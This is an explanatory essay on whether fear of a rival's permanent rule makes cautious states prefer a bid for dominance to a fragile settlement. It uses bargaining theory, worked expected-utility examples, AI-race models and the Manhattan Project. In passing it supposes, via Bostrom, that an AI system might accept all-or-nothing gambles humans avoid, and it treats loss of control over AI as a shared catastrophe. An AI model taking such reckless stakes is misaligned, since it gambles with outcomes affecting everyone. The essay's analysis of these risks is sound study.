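# Fear of a rival's permanent victory as a reason to seek dominance over compromise

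## Why caution is usually thought to favour compromise

A state facing a powerful and hostile rival has broadly two strategies. It can make a *bid for dominance*, trying to gain a lead large enough to impose terms on all others, or it can seek a *settlement*, a negotiated arrangement in which the rival powers keep their own shares and limit what each may do. American leaders faced this choice in the late 1940s, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence raises the choice again, because the first state to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds skilled humans at almost all cognitive work, might gain a lead that no other state could close.

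Bargaining theorists usually tie the choice between dominance and compromise to attitudes to risk. On their account, people who want the best possible future have some reason to gamble on winning it, while people who mainly want to avoid terrible futures should divide the world and keep the peace. A contrary argument also starts from caution. If the rival's victory would bring permanent totalitarian rule or suffering on a vast scale, losing is itself the terrible future, and a cautious person may want above all to win.

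### Four kinds of view

The *expected value* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An option with a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth 0 has an expected value of 60.

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill use gambles to assign values to possible futures. They set human extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach at 1. A future is then worth 0.5 if a person would be indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a fair coin between the best future and extinction. The values therefore already reflect an attitude to risk.

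On a *linear view*, value rises in proportion to the resources well used, and a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. Someone with this view thinks two happy planets are exactly twice as good as one, and is indifferent between one planet for certain and a coin toss between two and none. On a *concave view*, each further improvement adds less value than the last, so a sure middling outcome is better than an even gamble between the best and the worst. Someone who thinks one flourishing planet achieves most of what matters would not risk it to gain a second. *Curvature* is how quickly the added value shrinks on a concave view, and so how much more weight the view gives to losses than to equal gains.

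Someone with a *worst-case-averse view* chooses mainly or only by how bad, or how likely, the worst outcome is. For example, they might reject any plan that could end in world tyranny, whatever else it might achieve. The purest version is *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome counts as much as an even chance. No method of scoring outcomes and averaging the scores by probability can reproduce that behaviour.

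A *suffering-focused view* gives preventing severe suffering priority over creating good things. Someone who holds it would spare one planet from torment before filling ten others with happy people. This view about what is bad doesn't determine how to treat risk. A suffering-focused person can be linear about suffering, counting twice as much of it as twice as bad.

### The case for settling

Suppose two states contest all the world's resources. They can split them equally, or one can refuse and take a 60% chance of winning everything and a 40% chance of getting nothing. If value is proportional to the share a state controls, the gamble is worth 0.6 and the split 0.5, so the state should gamble. If value is instead the square root of that share, the split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71 of the maximum value, while the gamble is still worth 0.6, so the state should settle.

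| View | Sure half | 60% chance of everything | Chance of winning at which the gamble draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Concave (square root) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 71% |
| More strongly concave (fourth root) | 0.84 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Maximin | worst case: half | worst case: nothing | 100% |

A cautious state can prefer a settlement that gives it less than it would win on average by fighting. With the square-root function, a state with a 60% chance of total victory should accept anything above 36% of the resources, because √0.36 is 0.6.

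Political scientists know a version of this argument from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when fighting is costly and they could agree beforehand on the division the war would tend to produce. In his example, two parties bargain over $100. Each can instead pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds, which is worth $30 on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if state A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to A and its rival are fractions a and b of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

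The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war exists even for states with no aversion to risk. Risk aversion widens it, and Fearon notes that if both sides are risk-averse, a range remains even when war costs nothing. In the square-root example, if war costs nothing and the stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, both states prefer any division that gives it between 36% and 84% to fighting. In this approach, according to a 2025 essay from IGCC, the University of California's institute on conflict and cooperation, power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

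Fearon thinks most leaders dislike such gambles, since a leader who kept accepting them would sooner or later lose the state. He names Hitler as a possible exception. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a similar point about states with a commanding lead. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, he argues that people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that an artificial system might not be. A commenter on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book, applied this to the American nuclear monopoly, saying the United States would probably have declined even odds of world hegemony and destruction. This is conjecture, since nobody put the choice to Washington in those terms, but it is consistent with the view that leaders avoid such gambles.

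The argument has also persuaded people whose first concern is suffering. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them, racing to build the first *AGI*, AI that matches skilled humans at almost all cognitive work. The winner would control the future. Each side has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so racing has an expected value of 50. But the two sides care most about different things. The welfarists could remove the animals the ecologists value least, mostly insects, and leave the large and rare species alone. If each side values that compromise at 60, both gain 10 on average by not racing.

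That result holds even if neither side is risk-averse and one is stronger than the other. When Tomasik gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning and applies a standard bargaining formula, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, compromise gives the ecologists about 88 instead of 80 and the welfarists about 34 instead of 20. Risk aversion on even one side adds to the gain from compromise, much as insurance benefits its buyers. The exception is an agent with increasing returns, which Tomasik thinks is rare. If the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size, half the universe's matter would yield only a quarter of the value, so a 50% chance of getting all of it would be better.

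### Whose values are really concave?

Common intuitions about the far future are strongly concave. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse) compare a guaranteed peaceful, abundant world of a hundred billion free and happy people with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

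Forethought sorts moral views by whether value has a ceiling. On an *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good a world could be, and the most plausible unbounded views are linear. With some 20 billion galaxies in reach, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible on a linear view. On a *bounded* view, no world can exceed some fixed amount of value. Such a view is concave, as the case for settlement requires, but it is almost linear in practice if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe. Humanity's contribution is then a tiny addition to an enormous total, and a curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch.

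To keep valuing each further gain less than the last, a view must put a fairly low ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views hard to defend, partly because they can reject an option that offers at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of overall goodness. That may well be right as moral philosophy, but it weakens the case for compromise less as a guide to politics. Few governments or voters have aims on the scale of galaxies, and over the range they do care about, they surely value each further gain less.

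Bounded views also differ in how they handle bad things. One method subtracts bads from goods and applies the ceiling to the balance. The other, which Forethought considers more natural, values goods and bads separately and then adds the results. Under this second method, good things soon approach their ceiling and stop adding much, while bad things still count in full. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars could therefore lose more than half its potential value if a single star's worth of resources went to something terrible. There is also no obvious limit to how bad things can get, since any dystopia could be larger or crueller.

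### Trade between values, and threats

People with concave views and people with linear views make good trading partners. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society in which most people want a comfortable, common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, each gets nearly everything it wanted. Some values can even be satisfied with the same resources, as when people who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom build one society that has both.

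Two people with linear views have much less to gain from compromising with each other. If each wants all available matter in their own very particular arrangement, a compromise can hardly do better than dividing the matter between them. Two worshippers of rival gods, despite their superficial similarity, may gain less from a bargain with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist. People whose modest wants are easy to satisfy now may become effectively linear once they are very rich, because only the wants that never diminish are left. Forethought gives this as a reason the same bargaining procedure could produce very different results at different times.

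Bargaining among several powers also makes room for threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over resources, and whether or not he gives in, he would prefer a world without her. If even a small but meaningful share of future resources goes to carrying out such threats, Forethought expects a future at least half as good as the best feasible one to be likely on only one type of view, which puts a ceiling on value, subtracts bads from goods, and does not weigh bads very heavily. If threats are prevented, compromise and trade fall short of that standard only on linear views. Threats therefore most trouble people who weigh bads heavily, and a settlement leaves more than one party able to make them. But the essay also lists concentrated power among the obstacles to a good future, since a small group of winners is less likely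 to include anyone with the right values.

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that even on a linear view, gathering as much power as possible is not generally the sensible course. Someone who holds a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold has still changed the future very little, and could probably do more by improving prospects that many people share. A footnote concedes that the argument fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful, so it gives a superpower little reason to hold back.

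### What the argument takes for granted

The examples so far assume that the settlement holds, so a state that accepts half the world keeps it. An actual settlement depends on a rival keeping its promise. One of Fearon's main explanations of war is that states may fail to reach a bargain both would prefer because one of them would later have an incentive to renege, and no authority above them can enforce the terms. Tomasik accepts that his trades need reliable enforcement and that this is much harder to get in AI development, especially once one faction controls everything and faces no opposition. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, though the states would have to reach that point without one of them winning first.

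The examples also treat losing as getting nothing. Fearon and Tomasik both score total defeat at 0, and a square-root function cannot go lower. That is reasonable for a dispute over money or a province, but much less so when 0 stands for extinction, because life under a victorious enemy could be worse than no life at all. On many of the views above, there is no limit to how much worse it could be.

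If the settlement is certain to hold, the prospect of a terrible defeat is a reason to avoid the race, which carries a 40% chance of that defeat. It counts against the settlement only when the settlement might collapse and leave the rival in control. A cautious party would therefore prefer the race only if the settlement is fragile and the rival's victory would be much worse than nothing.

Such a victory is so bad because it is permanent. *Lock-in* is a state of the world in which some regime or set of values can no longer be removed, or only with great difficulty, and *rival lock-in* is the lock-in of a victorious adversary's rule. MacAskill lists institutions enforced by AGI among the developments that could bring about something like lock-in within a lifetime. In these discussions, the usual route to lock-in is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and power sufficient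 for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that this may require far more than the power to destroy, because the winner might also have to be safe from every later attack.

The worst outcome of a race for dominance is a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that strikes both sides, such as nuclear war or loss of control over AI. A hurried race may make one more likely. A cautious state deciding whether to seek dominance therefore has to compare the risk of ruin from a failed settlement with the risk of ruin from a race that goes wrong.

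## A worked choice between a bid for dominance and a fragile settlement

Suppose a state leads a hostile rival in some decisive technology and must choose between a bid for dominance and a settlement. The case and its numbers are invented for illustration. The bid has a 70% chance of giving the state dominance, a 20% chance of ending in a shared catastrophe, and a 10% chance of ending in rival lock-in, where the rival wins and locks in its rule. The settlement has an 80% chance of holding and a 20% chance of ending in rival lock-in because the rival cheats.

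This state values its own dominance at 1, a settlement that holds at 0.5, a shared catastrophe at 0.02 and the rival's permanent rule at 0, the value previously given to extinction. It considers both the catastrophe and the rival's rule terrible, but the catastrophe very slightly less so.

### How the answer reverses twice

A formula can turn these scores into values that reflect different degrees of caution:

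u(x) = (1 − e^(−ax)) / (1 − e^(−a))

Here x is the score and a is the curvature. As a approaches 0, u(x) approaches x, which is the linear view. As a rises, the curve climbs more steeply from 0 and then flattens. At a = 6, a settlement that is certain to hold is worth 0.953, so the state would give it up for a gamble between its own dominance and rival lock-in only if the chance of dominance were above 95%.

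On the linear view, the bid is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.704 and the settlement is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. At a = 6, the settlement is worth more than the bid (0.762 against 0.723), which is the standard argument for compromise. But at a = 100, the bid is again worth more (0.873 against 0.80).

| Curvature | Bid | Settlement | Bid, disasters swapped | Settlement, disasters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
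| 0 (linear) | 0.704 | 0.400 | 0.702 | 0.404 |
| 6 | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.711 | 0.785 |
| 20 | 0.766 | 0.800 | 0.733 | 0.866 |
| 100 | 0.873 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.973 |
| No limit | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 1.000 |

The settlement is better only when a lies between about 4.3 and 34.7. At moderate curvature, half the world is worth nearly as much as all of it, so winning adds too little to justify a 30% chance of catastrophe. At extreme curvature, even the gap between 0 and 0.02 matters a great deal. At a = 100, a catastrophe is worth 0.865, almost as much as victory, so rival lock-in is the only serious loss. The bid is then better because it has a 10% chance of ending that way, compared with 20% for the settlement.

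The last two columns swap the scores of the two disasters, so that the catastrophe gets 0 and rival lock-in 0.02, and keep the probabilities and curvature the same. At a = 100 the settlement then wins by 0.973 to 0.786, because it carries no risk of catastrophe in this example. Extreme curvature favours whichever option makes the worst outcome less likely, whether or not that option is a compromise.

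Few people are as cautious as a = 100 implies. Someone with that curvature would choose a guaranteed catastrophe over a gamble with an 86% chance of dominance and a 14% chance of rival lock-in. The result also depends on the small gap between the two disasters' scores. If both score 0, the settlement is the better choice at every curvature above about 3.9, but if the catastrophe scores 0.1, the bid is better at every curvature.

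Maximin can't decide the original case at all, since both options could end in rival lock-in.

The double reversal doesn't depend on this particular formula. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, keeps values linear and represents caution through the weights on outcomes. He uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, which starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the increase in value from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a reduced version of the probability of doing at least as well as that better outcome. A simple way to reduce the probability is to raise it to a power k greater than 1.

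Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between a charity that reduces the risk of human extinction and one that works for a painless end to humanity. He values a long, happy future at 10¹⁹ years of extremely happy life and treats a long, miserable future as equally bad. He makes the happy future a hundred times as likely, but moderate risk aversion (k a little above 1.5) still favours the charity that would end humanity, because extinction removes the chance of the miserable future. He leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject one of the premises.

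If the state in the worked example applies Buchak's rule to its original scores, the settlement ranks above the bid only when k, which rises with caution, is between about 5.7 and about 27. The bid ranks higher at values below or above that range. A person with k = 5.7 is already very cautious and would prefer 2 units of utility for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing. The moderate caution that reversed Pettigrew's ranking therefore leaves the bid ahead here.

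A government also has to decide whose attitude to risk should guide its choice. Pettigrew imagines a climber leading seven others on one rope, where a fall would badly injure them all. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not, and he thinks the leader should turn back. He concludes that when a choice could seriously harm others, the more risk-averse among them should get extra weight. A government that followed this advice would act as if its curvature were higher, which could lead it to choose either the bid for dominance or the settlement.

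### The rule behind the numbers

A general rule is easier to find by measuring every outcome against a settlement that holds. Let G be how much better own dominance is than that settlement, K how much worse a shared catastrophe is, and L how much worse rival lock-in is. Write p for probabilities under the bid and q for probabilities under the settlement. Compared with a settlement that is certain to hold, the two options are worth:

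- Bid: p_dom × G − p_cat × K − p_lock × L
- Settlement: −q_cat × K − q_lock × L

The bid is better if the first is larger, which means:

p_dom × G + (q_lock − p_lock) × L > (p_cat − q_cat) × K

With the numbers above, the condition for preferring the bid is 0.7G + 0.1L > 0.2K. The left side contains the bid's two advantages, a chance of the larger prize and a lower chance of rival lock-in. The right side is its disadvantage, the added risk of catastrophe.

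On the linear view, G is 0.5, so the prize alone justifies the bid. At a = 6, G is only about 0.05, while L is 0.95 and K is 0.84. The left side is then 0.13 and the right side 0.17, so the settlement is better. At a = 100, G is nearly zero, L is 1 and K has fallen to 0.14. The left side is then 0.10 and the right side 0.03, so the bid is better.

When both losses are very large compared with the prize, G drops out. The bid then wins only if:

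(q_lock − p_lock) × L > (p_cat − q_cat) × K

In the example this means L > 2K. The bid halves the risk of rival lock-in, from 20% to 10%, but carries a 20% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth making only if rival lock-in is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. How to compare the two disasters is a separate philosophical question, but someone who has an answer can use the rule to choose.

Insurance economists have found something similar. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, surveys research on *self-protection*, meaning spending that makes a loss less likely, such as buying stronger locks. More risk-averse people don't always spend more on it, because if a burglar gets in anyway, they have lost the price of the locks too. In one simple model, greater risk aversion increases the spending when the initial chance of loss is below one half and reduces it when the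 chance is above one half. The parallel with the bid is loose, since a lock costs a fixed sum and a bid risks a second disaster. But in both cases, someone's caution isn't enough to predict whether they will act to make a particular loss less likely.

### Flatness at the top and depth at the bottom

The exponential formula uses one number, a, for two different attitudes. One is *flatness at the top*, the belief that total victory is hardly better than a secure share, so that G is small. The other is *depth at the bottom*, the belief that some disasters are vastly worse than others, so that L may be many times K. Collins's *What can we infer about someone who rejects a 50:50 bet* explains that exponential utility reaches a maximum, beyond which extra wealth adds nothing. But the formula has no matching floor, and increasing a both flattens the top and deepens the bottom.

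A government can easily want the whole world without greatly fearing rival lock-in, or the reverse. One that would be content with half the world, and considers rival lock-in and nuclear war about equally bad, has a small G and roughly equal losses. It should settle, because 0.1L is less than 0.2K. A government that wants the whole world and thinks rival lock-in ten times as bad as war has two reasons to make the bid. If it then decides that half the world is enough, it loses one of those reasons but should still bid, since L is well above 2K. Being content with half removes only the attraction of the prize, and the choice then depends on how the losses compare.

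A lower bound on value limits how large L can be. Suppose a catastrophe takes the world 60% of the way from a secure settlement to the worst possible value. Then L can be at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times K, however cruel the rival is. The example requires a factor of two, so the settlement is the better choice on a view that is also flat at the top.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that any meaningful lower bound is defensible. If a world is already close to the bound, adding vast amounts of suffering hardly makes it worse. A view that counts good and bad things separately could then recommend adding that suffering in exchange for a few small benefits, which they think is plainly wrong. Without a lower bound, L can grow indefinitely. K might too, since uncontrolled AI could also cause suffering on a vast scale.

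An example in the same essay shows how much the alternative to the bid matters. Its "upside-focused option" has the same probabilities as the bid, with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Its "safety-focused option" has a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future, a 5% chance of extinction and no chance of dystopia. On a view that puts a limit on how good a future can be but effectively none on how bad, the best future scores 1, the limited utopia 0.8, extinction 0 and the worst dystopia −10,000. The upside-focused option then has an expected value of about −999, and the safety-focused option 0.77.

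Suppose the safe option is replaced with a fragile settlement that has an 80% chance of the limited utopia and a 20% chance of dystopia. On the same view, the settlement is worth about −1,999, so the gamble is the less terrible choice. The gamble is also better on the other two views. On the view with a floor at −1, the gamble is worth 0.60 and the settlement 0.44. On the view with no bounds, where the limited utopia has almost no value, the gamble is worth 0.60 and the settlement −0.20.

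The agreement among the three views also helps someone who is unsure which one is right. When the alternative to the gamble is the safe option, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the ranking depends on how one converts the views to a common scale. One conversion makes the gamble far worse than extinction, and another makes it much better than the safe option. When the alternative is the fragile settlement, all three views prefer the gamble, so the conversion doesn't matter. But this agreement depends on treating the settlement's collapse as the worst possible dystopia, and a rival's permanent rule might be much less bad than that.

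Some models rule out a deep loss by assumption. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and the cost of losing control of the technology can be any size. If the rival wins safely, the losing state gets between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the advantage goes to the winner, so its payoff is never negative. K can therefore grow without limit, while L is capped. In the model, pausing becomes in each state's interest once the cost of catastrophe is high enough, as the rule would predict. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction would object to the cap on L.

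### Making the settlement firmer

The settlement in the example has a 20% chance of collapse. Call this chance c. If the prize from dominance is negligible, the rule says that the settlement wins when:

c < 0.1 + 0.2 × K/L

If the two disasters are equally bad, the state should settle as long as the chance of collapse is below 30%. If rival lock-in is ten times as bad, the threshold is 12%. As L grows without limit relative to K, the threshold falls to 10%, the chance of rival lock-in under the bid. The exponential formula gives a threshold of about 24% at a = 6 and 12.7% at a = 100. On the linear view, the state should make the bid even if the settlement is certain to hold, because the settlement is then worth 0.5 and the bid 0.704.

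Verification could therefore change a cautious state's choice without changing its values. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on hardware that could help states enforce AI agreements, estimates when a deal would be stable. If the chance of catastrophe without coordination is at least 10%, then on the paper's other assumptions, defecting would benefit a state only if it had at least a 74% chance of winning the race by doing so. The sooner other states detect a defection, the less likely the defector is to win.

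Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two AI firms that each choose how fast to develop their technology. They think the model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. Once the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of progress in safety, both firms are exposed to a disaster that would end all their profits. If new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, a firm that breaks a joint slowdown can build up a lead before its competitor responds. A longer delay allows a bigger lead and makes the slowdown harder to sustain. Greater transparency about work inside the firms should therefore make a settlement less fragile.

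A state can also try to limit the damage if the other side cheats, for example by keeping enough research capacity to catch up. Economists call spending that makes a loss smaller *self-insurance*, and sprinkler systems are a standard example. According to Courbage and colleagues, more risk-averse people do spend more on self-insurance in the basic model, though this may not hold if the protection is unreliable.

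Such a reserve could matter a great deal, because the example makes the harsh assumption that every collapse ends in rival lock-in. If a collapse instead restarts the race with the bid's original odds, the settlement's overall chance of rival lock-in is 2% and its chance of catastrophe is 4%, both lower than the bid's. At a = 100, the settlement scores 0.975 against the bid's 0.873. In the limit of extreme curvature, the bid can score higher only if more than half of all collapses end in rival lock-in. The argument for racing now therefore requires both an untrustworthy rival and a reason to think that being cheated later would leave the state much worse placed than it is today.

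### Do the invented probabilities matter?

No one can measure the chance that a future treaty will collapse into a rival's permanent rule, because no such regime has ever existed. Estimates of catastrophe are a little better grounded but vary widely. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk. They cite median forecasts of around 5% for human extinction, and survey data in which between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10% or more. They also cite an older survey that put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%.

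*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing would substantially increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It adds that cooperation can reduce the risk of an adversary gaining such an advantage. If these claims are right, p_cat is higher and q_lock is lower than in the example, and both changes favour settlement.

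The next table shows how many times worse than a catastrophe rival lock-in has to be before the bid is the better choice. The calculation still uses a 10% chance of rival lock-in under the bid, and treats the prize as negligible and the settlement as carrying no risk of catastrophe.

| Settlement's chance of rival lock-in | Bid's catastrophe risk 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | never | never | never |
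| 12% | 5 times | 10 times | 15 times |
| 15% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 20% | 1 time | 2 times | 3 times |
| 30% | 0.5 times | 1 time | 1.5 times |

A settlement would look worse if it also carried some risk of catastrophe. If that risk were 5%, the factor in the original example would fall from 2 to 1.5.

To see which results are robust, we can vary the bid's risk of catastrophe from 10% to 30%, its risk of rival lock-in from 5% to 15%, and the settlement's risk of rival lock-in from 10% to 30%. The linear result holds throughout these ranges, because the bid is worth at least 0.556 and the settlement at most 0.45. More generally, someone who gives a secure half share a score of 0.5 should always make the bid if it has at least an even chance of dominance.

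The results for cautious states no longer hold. At a = 6, the bid is worth between 0.58 and 0.86 and the settlement between 0.67 and 0.86, so either could be the better choice. The ranges also overlap in the limit of extreme curvature, where the bid is worth 0.85 to 0.95 and the settlement 0.70 to 0.90. Someone who maximises expected value could still get a definite answer by replacing each range with its average, but that answer would be only as reliable as the averages.

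Some conclusions don't require precise probabilities. If a settlement is no more likely than the bid to end in either disaster, anyone who cares little about the extra prize should settle, however bad they think each disaster is. The rule depends only on differences between the options, so a risk that is the same under both has no effect. Dividing every risk of disaster by ten leaves the factor of two unchanged, but the losses must then be larger for the prize to be negligible.

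The estimate of the settlement's collapse risk matters most near the 10% threshold. A state that cares little about the prize should settle if the risk is 8% but might not if it is 12%, and no analyst could reliably tell those two figures apart for an unprecedented treaty. But even at 12%, with the bid's other odds unchanged, bidding is the better choice only for someone who thinks rival lock-in is more than ten times as bad as the catastrophe. Most people can therefore be quite unsure of the exact risk without changing their choice.

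## The Manhattan Project and the fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, grew out of fear that Germany would build one first. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered *fission*, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Within weeks, several physicists realised that each split might also release enough neutrons to cause more, and that such a chain reaction could power a bomb. Many of the physicists who worried most about this were refugees from Nazi rule. They thought it would be worse for Hitler alone to have a bomb than for both sides to have one.

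Physicists first tried secrecy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933, pressed his colleagues not to publish. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that one group of physicists tried in the spring of 1939 to keep chain-reaction results out of print. This pact of silence was a small compromise that any one group could break, and it failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April. Ord (2022) writes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that the Germans held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and that their war office started a project immediately afterwards.

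That August, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to prepare. According to a US Department of Energy history, Einstein believed the German government was supporting chain-reaction research and urged the American government to do the same. A memorandum by the exiled physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls launched the British programme. They argued that no shelter would protect people against an atomic bomb, so the best reply to a German bomb was the threat of another. They concluded that Britain should start work at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb.

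The physicists were arguing for deterrence and gave no weight to the prize of dominance. They wanted to make one terrible outcome less likely, so the worked example's rule for a negligible prize applies to their case.

### Was the fear reasonable?

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable on the evidence of 1939. Germans had discovered fission, and Germany had a military project within months and some of the world's best physicists. Frisch later said that the idea of a bomb was "reasonably obvious" and that some German scientists had very probably had it too.

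Evidence from after the war mostly supports him. Ord points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a bomb. German scientists understood by July 1940 that plutonium might work as an explosive. In April 1942, three months before the Americans did, they showed that an experimental reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed.

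Germany's main weakness was a shortage of exceptional scientists, which the Nazis had largely caused. Half of the German nuclear physicists who had published before 1933 emigrated, and many helped the Allies. The refugees could perhaps have given this shortage more weight, since they were the scientists Germany had lost, but they could hardly have been confident that those who remained would fail.

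Ord concludes that racing was a reasonable way to stop Hitler from having the only bomb, though it had a drawback. The race probably made a German monopoly less likely but a German bomb more likely, because signs of American work slightly accelerated the German programme. After the war, Einstein said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. His regret is understandable, but nobody could have known that when he signed the letter.

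Fear of Germany also pushed the Americans towards other weapons. After their first reactor worked in late 1942, they worried that Germany might already have stored enough radioactive material to poison Allied food supplies. By mid-1943, some leading scientists were working out which isotopes would make the best poison for American use. They stopped when later analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to attempt such an attack. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the physicist Hans Bethe thought the hydrogen bomb a terrible idea but worked on it anyway, because he assumed that German scientists would also have thought of it.

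### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a small group of physicists in Berkeley to study bomb designs. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what a bomb's heat would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, but at high enough temperatures they can collide and fuse, which releases energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread around the world.

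Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake in Michigan. Sources disagree about the year. Nautilus and Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* both date the meeting to July 1943, and the library cites a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Ord puts it in the summer of 1942, as does *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The earlier date is more likely, because Bethe, who was in the Berkeley group, also remembered it as 1942. He told Horgan in an interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that he worked on the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and had convinced Oppenheimer by the time Oppenheimer returned from seeing Compton.

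Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a 1946 report, which stayed secret until the 1970s. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, by the historian Alex Wellerstein, cautions that the scientists may not have used exactly this reasoning before the first test. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy to the air faster than the air loses it. The calculation therefore compares two rates:

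- **Energy gained.** Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. Nobody had measured how often this happens, so the three scientists estimated it from the size of the nuclei and deliberately exaggerated the danger.
- **Energy lost.** Electrons in the hot gas give off X-rays. Air is transparent to X-rays, so their energy escapes.

The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the "safety factor" in the report, was lowest, at about 1.6, at temperatures of many billions of degrees. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and the reaction would also need a very large volume of air at the higher temperature.

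Later work confirmed the result. Wiescher and Langanke describe how physicists at Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure these reactions and found fusion even less likely than the report had assumed. According to a 1979 study, igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

The scientists sounded less certain at the time than some did later. The 1946 report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the conclusions rested on longer extrapolations, though he was trying to make the hydrogen bomb look safe by comparison. Soon after the war, Time reported, Bethe told a Senate committee that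 ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". He eventually called it "simply impossible". Accounts of Fermi's view also differ. Bethe said that Fermi never believed in the danger and took bets on it before the test as a joke. But Future and Cosmos (2018) quotes a book by Daniel Ellsberg, the former nuclear war planner, which states that Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance.

### Compton's exchange rate

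Compton later recalled that, on hearing Oppenheimer's news, he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". He considered extinction worse than Nazi rule, which matches the version of the worked example where the two disasters are swapped and extreme caution favours settlement.

Taken literally, the remark rules out any risk of extinction. But Compton and Oppenheimer continued the project while their colleagues studied the problem. Buck's article, based on an interview with Compton, gives a threshold that would explain this. According to Nautilus, Compton decided that the project should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter.

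The highest risk of extinction someone would accept to prevent a Nazi victory implies how much worse they consider extinction than Nazi rule. Suppose, for illustration, that building the bomb reduced the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. Someone who weighed only these two disasters and would accept an extinction risk of up to three in a million for that benefit would be treating extinction as about 33,000 times as bad as Nazi rule (0.1 divided by 0.000003). If Nazi rule were certain without the bomb and impossible with it, the same threshold would imply a factor of about 330,000. With Horgan's figure, both numbers are nine times as large.

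Such seemingly extreme ratios are easy to defend if Nazi rule could have ended one day, because people who survive a tyranny may eventually overthrow it, whereas extinction is permanent. They would be much harder to justify for a regime that could never fall.

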